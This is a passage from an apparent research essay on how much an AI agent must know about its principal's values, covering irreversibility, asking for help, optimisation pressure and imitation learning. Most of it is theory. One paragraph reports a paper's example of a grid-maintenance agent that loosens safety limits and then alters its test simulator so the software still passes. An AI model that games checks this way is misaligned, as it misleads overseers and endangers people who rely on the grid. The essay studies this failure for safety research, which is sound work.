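Each term is the value lost through a single bad decision if everything afterwards goes well, so no term can exceed ρ. By standard results, a common training method called stochastic gradient descent keeps the sum within about ρ√T when k = 1, as long as the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global minimum). Christiano expects a similar limit to hold for neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex, but his argument is heuristic.

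In the low-stakes setting, someone still has to know the principal's values well enough to correct the system. Christiano chose the setting to isolate the problem of finding a good training objective, not to eliminate it. He also warns that a world in which each change is small and slow can still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" if people can't understand what AI systems are doing.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

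Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study learning where a single mistake can be catastrophic. They observe that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. In some models the learner's actions have no permanent effect, in others it can always get back to where it was, and in others somebody resets it to the start after each attempt. The learner can then try everything and see what works. The usual guarantee is that its average regret per decision approaches zero, which allows any number of mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

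In their model, a mistake can cause a *catastrophe*, which they define as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as a disaster for society. The agent faces T situations in turn. In each, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes μ, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

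The chance of getting through the whole task is the product of these probabilities, so regret compares two products:

regret = (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T with the mentor's actions) − (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T with the agent's actions)

An agent can have a high average safety rate and still be likely to cause a catastrophe. If it is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps, its chance of finishing without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also require the agent to become self-sufficient, meaning that the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

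Neither is possible if the agent learns nothing about other situations from an answer about one. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalisation*, meaning that following the mentor's advice from a similar situation is almost as safe as following her advice for the present one. Formally, the difference in safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number.

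Their first theorem is that this isn't enough. In the worst case, regret approaches 1 for any agent whose rate of asking approaches zero, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section reveals nothing about the next. There are many more sections than questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections. But there are far fewer sections than decisions, so each section is wide enough for a wrong guess to be a real danger. Suppose the agent makes a million decisions, asks 1,000 questions and faces 10,000 sections, with L = 1. No single wrong action has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent acts wrongly about 450,000 times,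 so its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all its decisions is roughly 1 in 77,000.

This agent fails partly because mistakes are permanent and partly because its mentor's wishes have no pattern. In the construction, the number of separate facts to learn grows without limit as the task gets longer. Most people's values aren't like that, and the second theorem covers mentors who are more predictable.

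### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Suppose the agent knows that the mentor's rule belongs to a particular class, but not which rule it is. For example, the mentor might sell anything that would fetch less than a certain amount and keep the rest. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the class is learnable in the ordinary sense, where mistakes are recoverable, an agent that can ask for help can make both its regret and its rate of asking approach zero. A class counts as learnable if there is a strong limit on how varied its rules can be (a finite *Littlestone dimension*), or if there is a weaker limit (a finite *VC dimension*) and situations aren't aimed too precisely at the agent's weak points. The class of selling rules meets only the weaker limit.

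The agent that achieves this does two things:

1. It keeps a weighted list of rules the mentor might be following. At random intervals it asks her what she would do, and it reduces the weight of rules that gave the wrong answer. This limits the *number* of mistakes.
2. Before each action, it checks whether it has seen the mentor choose that action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. This limits the *cost* of each mistake, because local generalisation makes an error in a familiar situation nearly harmless.

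The total risk is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the most harm any one of them can do. The agent must set a threshold for how unfamiliar a situation has to be before it asks. A lower threshold makes mistakes less harmful but requires more questions, and the proof shows that some thresholds keep both the harm and the number of questions within bounds.

The theorem qualifies the case for reversibility by showing that irreversibility need not make values impossible to learn. With a mentor and local generalisation, Plaut and colleagues find that, under their two conditions, any class of rules that is learnable when mistakes are recoverable is also learnable when they aren't. However, the agent has to get its answers from the mentor before it acts instead of learning from the results. It must recognise situations unlike any she has already ruled on, but it doesn't need to know all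 her wishes at the start.

Recognizing that a case is new is demanding, and it requires some knowledge of the principal's values. Two brooches may look almost identical, but the owner's late sister gave her one of them. An agent that compares only size, age and price will treat permission to sell the other brooch as permission to sell the gift. Plaut and colleagues discuss a medical example in the sequel to their paper. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot would normally carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a way of describing the spots that treats them as different. With the brooches, the agent has to know that gifts from relatives matter to the owner, but not how much. Before an irreversible act, then, an agent must know enough about what matters to its principal to see that a case is new. It can learn how much those things matter by asking.

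### Doing well as well as avoiding disaster

An agent that never acts may avoid every catastrophe, but it would be a poor assistant. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), considers agents that must also get good results. It begins with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell in advance which is which. Trying either action risks permanent low reward, and avoiding it risks missing permanent high reward, but the agent can learn which action to take by asking a mentor once.

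Some earlier definitions of success compared the agent with an ideal policy only in the situations that the agent had reached. Under those definitions, an agent in Hell counts as successful, because every action available there is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows her own path. If she reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, nearly the greatest possible.

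Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can make its average regret under this definition approach zero while its rate of asking also approaches zero, even if it never sees the same situation twice. They first convert an ordinary learning method that sees every correct answer into one that sees only some of them. They then add the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations so that the method avoids catastrophe. Finally, they show that any method that avoids catastrophe well enough in general will also get good results. This last step works because regret has two parts: the loss from ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the situations the agent does reach. If the limit on regret in the catastrophe model is R, the first part is at most T × R and the second is at most R.

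The guarantees can require a great many questions. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the share of decisions on which the agent asks is at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and other factors.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation (n) | Share of a million decisions on which the agent asks | Decisions needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10 thousand |
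| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

These figures show only how the limit grows, and a real agent might need fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the rate is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and they expect that past data would help. Still, the pattern supports the view that breadth matters, because an agent whose work affects more of its principal's concerns will usually need more numbers to describe its situation, so it will have to ask more often.

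With n = 1 and a million decisions, the same calculation allows about 32 mistakes, each with at most about a 0.1% chance of catastrophe (taking L as 1), for a total of about 3%. Although risk can only accumulate as the agent works, the limit on total risk is lower for a longer task. This is because an agent that knows it will make more decisions can ask more questions in total and be stricter about what it treats as familiar.

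The results also depend on a mentor who is always available and an agent that measures similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues call detecting unfamiliar situations a major open problem and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They compare the agent only with its mentor, so if she would have sold the heirloom by mistake, the agent may too. Their model also leaves out learning from near misses, such as food poisoning that makes someone more careful with food. An agent that could learn from such mistakes might need to ask the mentor less often.

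### Irreversible but trivial

Irreversibility alone doesn't seem to require an agent to know its principal's values. An agent can't undo printing a boarding pass, but nobody would expect it to study the traveller's values first. Sunstein (2010) argues more generally that every loss is in a sense irreversible because time moves only forwards, so irreversibility needs something further, such as option value, to justify precaution.

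The clock shows what is missing. The earlier rule was to ask when qS > c, where q is the chance of error, S the loss from an uncorrected mistake and c the cost of asking. If reversing the mistake completely costs r and the principal always notices in time, she will reverse it only when that costs less than living with it. The rule then becomes:

ask before acting if q × (the smaller of S and r) > c

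If nobody can reverse an act, r is infinite and the earlier rule still holds. The table shows the new rule applied to the clock and to an old mug whose loss would cost £2, with a 25% chance of error for each.

| Benefit of knowing before the sale | Dealer returns it for £5 | Sale is final |
|---|---|---|
| Clock (£200 at risk) | £1.25 | £50 |
| Mug (£2 at risk) | 50p | 50p |

A £10 question is worth asking only before a final sale of the clock. Making a sale final multiplies the benefit of knowing in advance by 40 for the clock but doesn't change it for the mug, because nobody would pay £5 to recover a £2 mug. Raising the stakes from £2 to £200 multiplies the benefit by 100 if the sale is final and by only 2.5 if it isn't. The objection is therefore right that reversibility matters only in combination with stakes, but high stakes also do little to increase what an agent must know in advance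 if correction is cheap and prompt.

The theorems don't separate stakes from reversibility, because a catastrophe in them is a single harm so bad that the agent's only aim is to avoid it. The 2025 paper also includes a version that adds up irreversible damage instead of multiplying chances of survival, in which a trivial harm would count for little.

The rule also assumes that the agent can recognise a complete reversal. If the dealer replaces the owner's clock with an identical one, whether he has restored what she lost may depend on what she valued about the original.

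An agent can often make its actions easier to reverse without doing less of its job, for example by archiving a folder instead of deleting it or by choosing the dealer who accepts returns. It usually has much less control over the stakes, such as how much the clock means to its owner.

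## The case that the agent matters more than the task

Horizon, breadth, stakes and reversibility are features of the task, but two agents with the same task can need to know very different amounts about their principal's values. Some agents search much harder than others for the plan that best fits their instructions, and only some stop to ask when they are unsure. If either difference has a large enough effect, the agent matters more than the features of the task.

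### Searching harder with the same instructions

Suppose a family asks an agent for the cheapest cottage that sleeps five within two hours' drive. For most cottages, these instructions are enough. But one in a thousand is extremely cheap for a reason the family would hate and didn't think to mention, such as a quarry next door that starts blasting at dawn. An agent that compares ten cottages has about a 1% chance of finding one of these. An agent that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one and book it. Only the second agent really needs to know how the family feels about noise, although the task is the same.

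Searching harder makes a difference only if there is something unusual to find. An agent that can buy only one kind of paper from one shop will buy the same box however hard it searches.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (March 2026) develop the general argument in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy objective, the agent learns how its environment works, and it then follows whichever plan scores highest on the proxy. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about.

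Value knowledge here means the *mutual information* between the designer's true values and the proxy, which is roughly the number of bits about what the designer wants that the proxy contains. If the agent builds its proxy from a fixed-length message sent by the designer, the message must be at least that many bits long. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys at most one bit, so an agent that learns only by asking such questions must ask at least that many.

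### Worse than doing nothing useful

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance.

The *contemporary value* is the best expected result from a plan chosen with no information about either the environment or the designer's values. The paper's example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.

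The *primordial value* is the best expected result when a very capable agent maximises an objective unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with such an objective might change the world beyond recognition, and its competence makes its result much worse than the first robot's.

A catastrophe is any expected performance below a safety threshold, which lies somewhere between these two values. It doesn't have to be irreparable, unlike the harm that Plaut and colleagues study.

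Their example is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are few outages and when the software passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because a sensor reading crosses a limit and triggers a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A less capable agent would struggle to get any change accepted and leave the grid much as it was. The designer can forbid a particular trick once she knows about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

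### How many bits a safe objective needs

Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information in any proxy that keeps the agent's expected performance at or above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

D = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

V is the safety threshold. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results it is based on. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between V and b, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. The term p is the highest probability, across all possible outcomes, that an agent that understood its environment would bring about a given outcome if it tried, with each outcome's probability averaged over the environments the agent might face.

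The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any real task.

| Threshold (V) | Baseline term (b) | Best chance of attaining any one outcome (p) | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1 million | 4.0 million |

At ten seconds a question, a designer could answer 2,300 questions in under seven hours, but 2.3 million would take her more than three years of full-time work. Attainability accounts for most of the difference, since raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the minimum by only about 2.4.

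A simple case shows why attainability has so much influence. Suppose outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. One outcome in a hundred is good and the rest are worthless. (The baseline term here is the share of good outcomes.) The designer doesn't know which group will be possible when she writes the objective, so the objective has to pick out good outcomes in about half of the groups to reach a threshold of 0.5. Information about one group doesn't help with another. Each group takes 2.3 bits on average, so the objective needs 2.3 million bits, even though the agent will use only the part about the group that turns out to be possible.

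### Where the four features enter

An outcome in this model is a whole course of events, so a longer *horizon* can make each outcome harder to attain. Suppose one event happens each day, and it is equally likely to go either way whatever the agent does. The chance of any exact course of events is then about 1 in 1,000 after ten days and 1 in a million after twenty. Doubling the task from ten days to twenty therefore multiplies the minimum by about a thousand. This assumes that the designer's feelings about one course of events reveal nothing about her feelings about another, which is plainly false for three years of printer paper.

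*Stakes* have surprisingly little influence. The model measures value on a scale from −1 to 1 for every task, so the amount of money involved cancels out. Higher stakes can still raise the threshold, because a principal who will accept only a fixed loss in pounds needs a result closer to the best possible when more money is involved. But even a threshold of 1 would raise D only to 6.6 bits, less than three times its value at 0.5. (The definition also caps the threshold at the contemporary value, so a threshold of 0.9 makes sense only if an uninformed agent would already do very well.)

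*Breadth* matters partly because it can lower the baseline, b. If an outcome is good only when many separate concerns all turn out well, good outcomes are rare and b is low. This effect is also modest, since cutting b to a tenth multiplies the minimum by 1.7. Breadth has a larger effect through the number of outcomes that the designer values differently.

*Reversibility* doesn't appear in the formula. The designer states the objective once and nobody corrects it afterwards. The agent could undo its own mistake, but it would do so only if the proxy rewarded that.

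The theorem assumes an agent that knows its environment and fully maximises its proxy, and it doesn't compare this agent with a weaker one. In the formula, more power can reduce the knowledge required, contrary to the argument. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have p = 1, and 2.3 bits might be enough, because the designer would have to identify only one good outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the required knowledge rises steadily with an agent's power.

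### Outcomes that resemble one another

Theorem 1 assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one is good doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real preferences are far more structured. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into kinds. Outcomes of the same kind have the same value, but the values of different kinds are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p becomes the best chance of attaining any one *kind* of outcome.

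This can greatly reduce the minimum. One of the kinds must happen whatever the agent does, so if there are m kinds, at least one has a probability of at least 1/m. Dividing by p can therefore multiply D by at most m. If the household cares only whether it gets paper at a fair price, overpays or runs out, there are three kinds of outcome, and the theorem's minimum is at most about seven bits, however many ways three years of orders could unfold.

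A task needs at least a million kinds of outcome with unrelated values to reach 2.3 million bits with the same threshold and baseline. Twenty yes-or-no concerns provide that many combinations. But if the principal's preferences fit a weighted sum, the values of those combinations depend on only 19 free weights, and knowing each to ten bits takes 190 bits. So the theorem gives a huge minimum only when a task is broad *and* the principal's concerns interact with almost no pattern, as in the largest counts of trade-off weights.

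Marklund and colleagues doubt that generalisation helps much in practice. They consider a predictable environment where outcomes of the same kind are either all possible or all impossible, so sorting outcomes into kinds leaves p unchanged. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. Their assumption seems too pessimistic for most errands. An agent can nearly always find *some* way to keep a household supplied with paper, even if no particular way is certain to work.

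Their estimate for the coding agent also looks too high, because D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But for D to reach a terabyte, good outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2^(8 trillion). If one in a hundred is good, a few bits are enough to pick one out.

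### The same few bits in a weaker agent

Theorem 3 better supports the view that the agent matters most. It concerns an agent that is penalised for moving away from an uninformed starting policy. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, determines how far the agent will move to get a higher proxy score. For any positive amount of information, however small, there are a proxy containing no more than that amount and a value of λ that let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that some of the best uninformed policies actually turn out better than others.

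Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proxy in their proof is a faint copy of the true values mixed with random noise. An agent that leans slightly towards what the proxy favours will improve things on average, while one that searches for the highest possible proxy score will mostly select for noise. The recommender in the four-attribute example also did best when it stopped partway, for a similar reason.

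So a task that needs only a fraction of a bit of information about the principal's values with a mild optimiser can need much more with a strong one. However, the theorem doesn't show how large the improvement is, and it could be tiny. It also doesn't show how to find the right λ. In practice, developers keep a model close to the version they started from or stop training early, and either method gives up some of what a stronger agent could achieve.

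It is unclear how far this applies to current agents. Developers often train a system with early stopping and then freeze it, so it isn't explicitly maximising an objective when people use it. Marklund and colleagues say researchers still need to establish when frozen systems are safe.

Marklund and colleagues' results also assume that the designer must finish the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In the example with a million groups, suppose the agent first finds out which group is possible and then asks about outcomes in that group one at a time. Since one in a hundred outcomes is good, it needs about 100 questions on average to find a good one, and it doesn't need the other 999,999 entries in the contingency plan. They call continual learning a promising remedy. The designer could give feedback as she watches the agent work, the agent could ask her about outcomes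 it is unsure of, or it could learn what she wants from its surroundings. They have not yet proved when this prevents catastrophe.

### Trying to do what someone wants

An agent that maximises a fixed proxy has no reason to ask those 100 questions, because it already has an objective to pursue. Paul Christiano describes a different kind of agent in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this *intent alignment* in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP.

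Christiano's definition of alignment covers a system's motives but not its knowledge. Suppose an assistant buys apples for its principal because it thinks she likes them, when she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. An aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that she would mind one. Knowing more about her would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

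An aligned system would also try to learn its principal's preferences in the way she wants. Christiano says it should decide whether to ask her about apples and oranges by considering how important the choice is to her, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. The rule for when to ask, qS > c, uses the same three quantities. An agent like this can start a task knowing very little about its principal, because it treats what it knows as a guess and has a reason to improve that guess.

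Christiano defines alignment narrowly to separate it from the problem of understanding what people want, which he thinks is less urgent and probably calls for different techniques. He doesn't argue that an aligned assistant can do a good job with little knowledge. In his account, the agent still weighs the stakes, among other things, before it asks its principal.

How much an agent learns is a separate matter from how often it hears from its principal:

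| | Principal answers only at the start | Principal answers throughout |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns a few preferences** | A three-year order for printer paper | A removal firm that phones about each unlabelled box |
| **Agent learns many preferences** | An executor with a long letter of wishes | A housekeeper of twenty years |

An agent that asks one question a week for three years gets 156 answers, as many as it could get from a long interview on the first day. The weekly questions are likely to be more useful, because the agent can choose them based on what has happened. But by the end it may know as much about its principal as the agent that held the interview. As with planned renegotiation, willingness to ask mainly reduces what an agent must know *before it starts*. It reduces the total it must know only if many of the situations the interview would have covered never arise.

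Frequent contact matters most for an agent that relies on narrow value learning, since subgoals can become outdated.

### When the principal is busy

Agents that ask for information they lack need someone to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses a person who oversees several agents at once and has limited attention for their questions. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information the task requires. For example, an agent buying parts for a manager may not know the longest delivery time she would accept.

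In each period the agent can search old records for the answer, do other work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question, keep searching while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Delay, searching, notifying the manager and using her time for an answer all carry penalties. The manager is available only in some periods and can answer at most one question in each.

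Once the agent has nothing left to do but find the missing information, it should search until a certain number of attempts have failed and then ask. That number depends on how bad it is to interrupt. In one of the paper's examples, the task and the missing preference stay the same, but the agent should ask at once if notifying the manager is no more than 1.5 times as bad as one period's delay, after three failed searches if it is 8 times as bad, and after six if it is 60 times as bad.

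One might expect an agent with other work to do to put off asking, but Wang and colleagues prove that it can be better for it to ask sooner. Suppose a period's delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the delivery limit is in the records, and one search will settle whether it is. The expected costs work out as follows:

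| Work left that doesn't need the answer | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period's work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching for an answer before it asks the manager. An agent with calculations to finish can do them while it waits for the manager's reply, but searching would take time away from them. The chance that the manager has to answer the question is 50% for the first agent and 75% for an agent with one period's work left. Both agents lack the same fact, so how often an agent asks is a poor guide to how much it needs to know.

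The manager's choice of which question to answer first also depends on what else is waiting. In another example, task A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent but its answer probably isn't there. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should help with A first. If there is also a task C, whose answer only she can supply, she should help with B first while the agent on A searches the records. That agent will probably find the answer without her, which leaves her free to help with C. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each task separately can always choose the right task to help with first.

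The cost of a question, c, therefore depends partly on the principal's schedule. When two agents have no other work and neither can find its answer alone, sharing the manager adds an expected cost equal to the lower of their delay costs per period divided by the chance that she is available. If she is free half the time and the delays cost 4 and 1 per period, the added cost is 2. Wang and colleagues used these pairwise costs to build a method for coordinating questions. Across 864 simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the best possible and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask.

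These results support the view that the task isn't decisive, since the same task can require different amounts of asking. But the model leaves out the hardest part of Christiano's proposal. Every agent in the model already knows what information it lacks, every answer is correct, and no agent can finish its task based on a wrong guess.

### Telling an agent or showing it

Even a principal who can be consulted may answer badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared two ways for people to convey their attitude to risk. The 267 subjects first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain payment or a chance of a larger one. Each then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them with real money. Finally, they made 13 new choices. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the subject's earlier choices and another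 copy the written instructions, and measured how many of the new choices each copy predicted.

| What the agent had | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| The subject's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Earlier choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of subjects, worse for 28%, and equally well for 27%. Just two reasonably difficult choices predicted as well on average as the instructions.

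The instructions seem to have failed because people found them hard to write, not because words can't convey attitudes to risk. When Claude wrote a description of each subject from the 13 choices, an agent with only that description reached 73%, though Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the subjects' own. The advantage of choices over instructions was greatest for people whose decisions departed most from standard economic theory, such as those who reversed a preference when both chances of winning shrank by the same proportion. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences may have more dimensions and so be harder to put into words.

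An agent that is ready to ask should therefore request a decision between two concrete options instead of a description. But the experiment doesn't test asking itself, since neither agent could choose its questions or follow up on an answer. It also covers only one attribute, money, and the sums were small. A family could hardly convey everything that matters about a weekend through 13 choices.

The gains from personal knowledge were small. Knowing the 13 choices helped an agent get about one more decision right out of 13 than knowing nothing about the subject. A standard economic model with a single risk-aversion number for each person and an allowance for random error did as well as Claude, at 75%. This fits the evidence from relatives and resuscitation, where knowing the individual also added little on a narrow question.

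Ellis and Huang also asked subjects which of the two agents should act for them. Among those for whom the choice made a difference, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Principals may be unable to tell how well an agent knows them, so an agent can't rely on its principal to notice that it hasn't asked enough.

### Noticing that there is something to ask

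An agent can ask only about what it notices, and it needs some knowledge of values to notice what matters. The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the satirical example of an AI that asks about the wrong thing. It carefully asks people their favourite colour, learns that it is red, then kills everyone and fills the universe with red paperclips.

*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, an essay on AI systems meant to have little impact on the world, describes an AI with only four possible outputs. Three turn on coloured lights and the fourth starts a nuclear war. The four look alike on any formal measure, so an agent that had to choose which to check with somebody first would need to know that people care much more about wars than about lights.

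Christiano accepts part of this objection. He says that an aligned system can also be wrong about when to ask. For example, it might keep quiet when it should speak because it doesn't understand when an interruption is acceptable. By his definition, an agent that sells an heirloom because it didn't think to ask is still aligned.

The best reply is that an agent needs much less detailed knowledge to notice that something might matter than to decide what to do about it, as with the two brooches. If a task affects twelve concerns, the agent needs a list of twelve things to know what might matter, but up to 4,094 trade-off weights to decide alone. Much of the list is common knowledge about people, which a language model may have before it starts working for its principal. The agent can also send the owner photographs of the whole room and ask what she wants to keep, which doesn't depend on the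 agent's own list.

This reply makes the agent's task easier, but the features of the task still matter. The list still grows with breadth, though more slowly than the number of weights. An agent that asks about everything to be safe uses up attention needed for other questions. In the errand simulation, an agent that did this over ten tasks scored lower than one that never asked.

The higher the stakes, the more reliably the agent must notice when it should ask. Suppose it notices with probability d, and otherwise sells the clock. The sale is final and has a 25% chance of losing the owner £200, while a question costs £10. The expected loss is then 50(1 − d) + 10d pounds, which is £10 if the agent always notices and £18 if it notices 80% of the time. If £20,000 were at risk instead, the expected loss at 80% would be about £1,000, and the agent would have to notice about 99.9% of the time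 to bring it below £15. It could still know very little about its principal, but it would have to recognise almost every decision that she would want to make herself.

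## Does horizon matter when breadth and reversibility are held fixed?

An agent needs to know far less about a family to order its paper for three years than to plan one weekend, and mistakes are easy to undo in both cases. But this comparison doesn't show that length has no effect, because the weekend also affects twice as many concerns. A fairer test would compare one order with eighteen, or one weekend with eighteen weekends that all involve the same money, health, faith and friendships.

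Nobody appears to have directly tested whether horizon matters when breadth and reversibility are held fixed. The closest evidence comes from theories of how agents learn from people, from ratings of occupational tasks, and from benchmarks that leave out part of an agent's instructions.

### When small errors build up

In *imitation learning*, an agent watches a demonstrator and learns to do what she does. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a small error rate can do much more harm in a long task. Suppose the agent chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations its demonstrator gets into. One error may take it into a situation she never faced, where her example no longer helps, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong. An error can happen at any of T steps and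 can spoil up to T steps, so the extra loss can be as high as

T × T × ε = T²ε

where one completely bad step counts as a loss of 1. In some problems the loss really does grow with the square of the number of steps.

It grows more slowly if the demonstrator corrects the agent. In a method called DAgger, the agent acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with what she would have done, and the agent retrains on all her answers so far. This teaches it what to do after its own mistakes. If ε is now its error rate in the situations it gets into itself, the limit becomes

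u × T × ε

Here u is the most that one error can add to the total loss if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If she can recover within a few steps, u is small however long the task is. If she can't, u can be as large as T, and the limit again grows with the square of T. Like Christiano's ρ, u combines the size of a mistake with the difficulty of recovering from it.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a system predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The example fits the paper orders well. The household always wants the same kind of paper, so the agent repeats whatever it bought last time. There are two kinds, and at each order the agent has a 1% chance of switching to the other one. If it switches to the wrong kind and nobody notices, it keeps buying that kind until another slip switches it back.

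| Orders | Wrong orders expected, nobody corrects | Wrong orders expected, each corrected before the next | Worst-case limit without correction (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 3.24 |
| 36 | 5.3 | 0.36 | 12.96 |

With correction, 1% of orders are wrong however long the arrangement lasts. A three-year arrangement therefore requires a more accurate agent than a single order does only if the household's tolerance for wrong orders applies to the whole task.

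But the uncorrected agent already had the one fact it needs about the household, which paper they want, when it placed the first order. It goes wrong because it relies on its own last order instead of the original instruction.

Errors also compound when an agent copies what people do without knowing why they do it. Suppose the agent orders ten boxes by mistake. The household has never had ten boxes, so its past behaviour doesn't show what to do next, and the agent may keep ordering. An agent that knew the household was short of cupboard space would stop. Long tasks make knowing people's reasons more useful than having a record of their actions, but the agent needs to know the same reasons whether the task lasts one year or ten.

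### One rule for every step

Even plain copying doesn't have to get harder as tasks get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider the chance that an agent will differ from its demonstrator *anywhere* in a run, instead of counting errors step by step. The agent faces the same situations as the demonstrator until they first differ, so unfamiliar situations add no extra penalty. If a run is worth at most R, a 2% chance of any difference can lower the expected value by no more than 2% of R.

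Their main result assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and that her rule is one of N rules the agent considers. After n complete demonstrations, the extra loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R × ln(2N/δ) ÷ n

The number of steps doesn't appear. With 1,000 possible rules and 95% confidence, about 850 demonstrations are enough to keep the loss within 10% of R, whether each has 18 steps or 1,800. (That is an absurd number of demonstrations for printer paper, but the formula covers the worst case.)

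Length can still matter through R, if each step adds something more to lose, or through N, if each step needs its own rule. The table shows how doubling the number of steps changes the number of demonstrations needed to keep the *total* loss under a fixed limit.

| | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| **Total value at stake stays fixed** | No change | Doubles |
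| **Every step adds the same amount at stake** | Doubles | Quadruples |

If the limit applies to the average loss per step instead, the bottom row becomes "no change" and "doubles". The paper orders belong in the left-hand column, because the household wants the same thing every time. The personal assistant is closer to the right-hand column, because its work is more varied, covering its principal's bereavement, job offer and quarrel with a neighbour.

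Foster and colleagues also prove that when one rule covers every step, no method of correcting the agent can improve on plain copying in general, even if the agent's mistakes are easy to recover from. But correction has a clear advantage when each step needs a separate rule.

The theory was tested by training agents to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game for different lengths of time. As the tasks got longer, the loss as a share of what was at stake stayed the same for the robot and fell slightly for the game. In a simpler test on generating text, length made little difference, although the results were less clear.

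The theory has two limits. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random and each step adds to the possible loss, doubling the steps can quadruple the demonstrations needed, even with a single rule. The guarantee also depends on the agent considering the right rule. If the household chooses paper partly because an elderly relative has poor eyesight, and none of the rules the agent considers involves legibility, the agent has a gap in scope that the formula doesn't cover.

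### One person, many tasks

An agent that serves somebody for years will usually do many different tasks for her. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how often such an agent has to make mistakes. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone values from what she does.) Each task has a known goal, such as parking a car. The person also has concerns that stay the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers, and she can't simply tell the agent what they are. The agent proposes what to do, and if the result would be more than ε worse than the best one, she counts the proposal as a mistake and demonstrates what she would have done.

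The agent keeps a set of all the weights she might put on her concerns and acts as if the weights at the centre of the set were the true ones. Each mistake rules out the part of the set on one side of the centre. It never rules out weights very close to the true ones, so the set can't shrink for ever and the mistakes must stop. If d is the number of concerns, their total is at most
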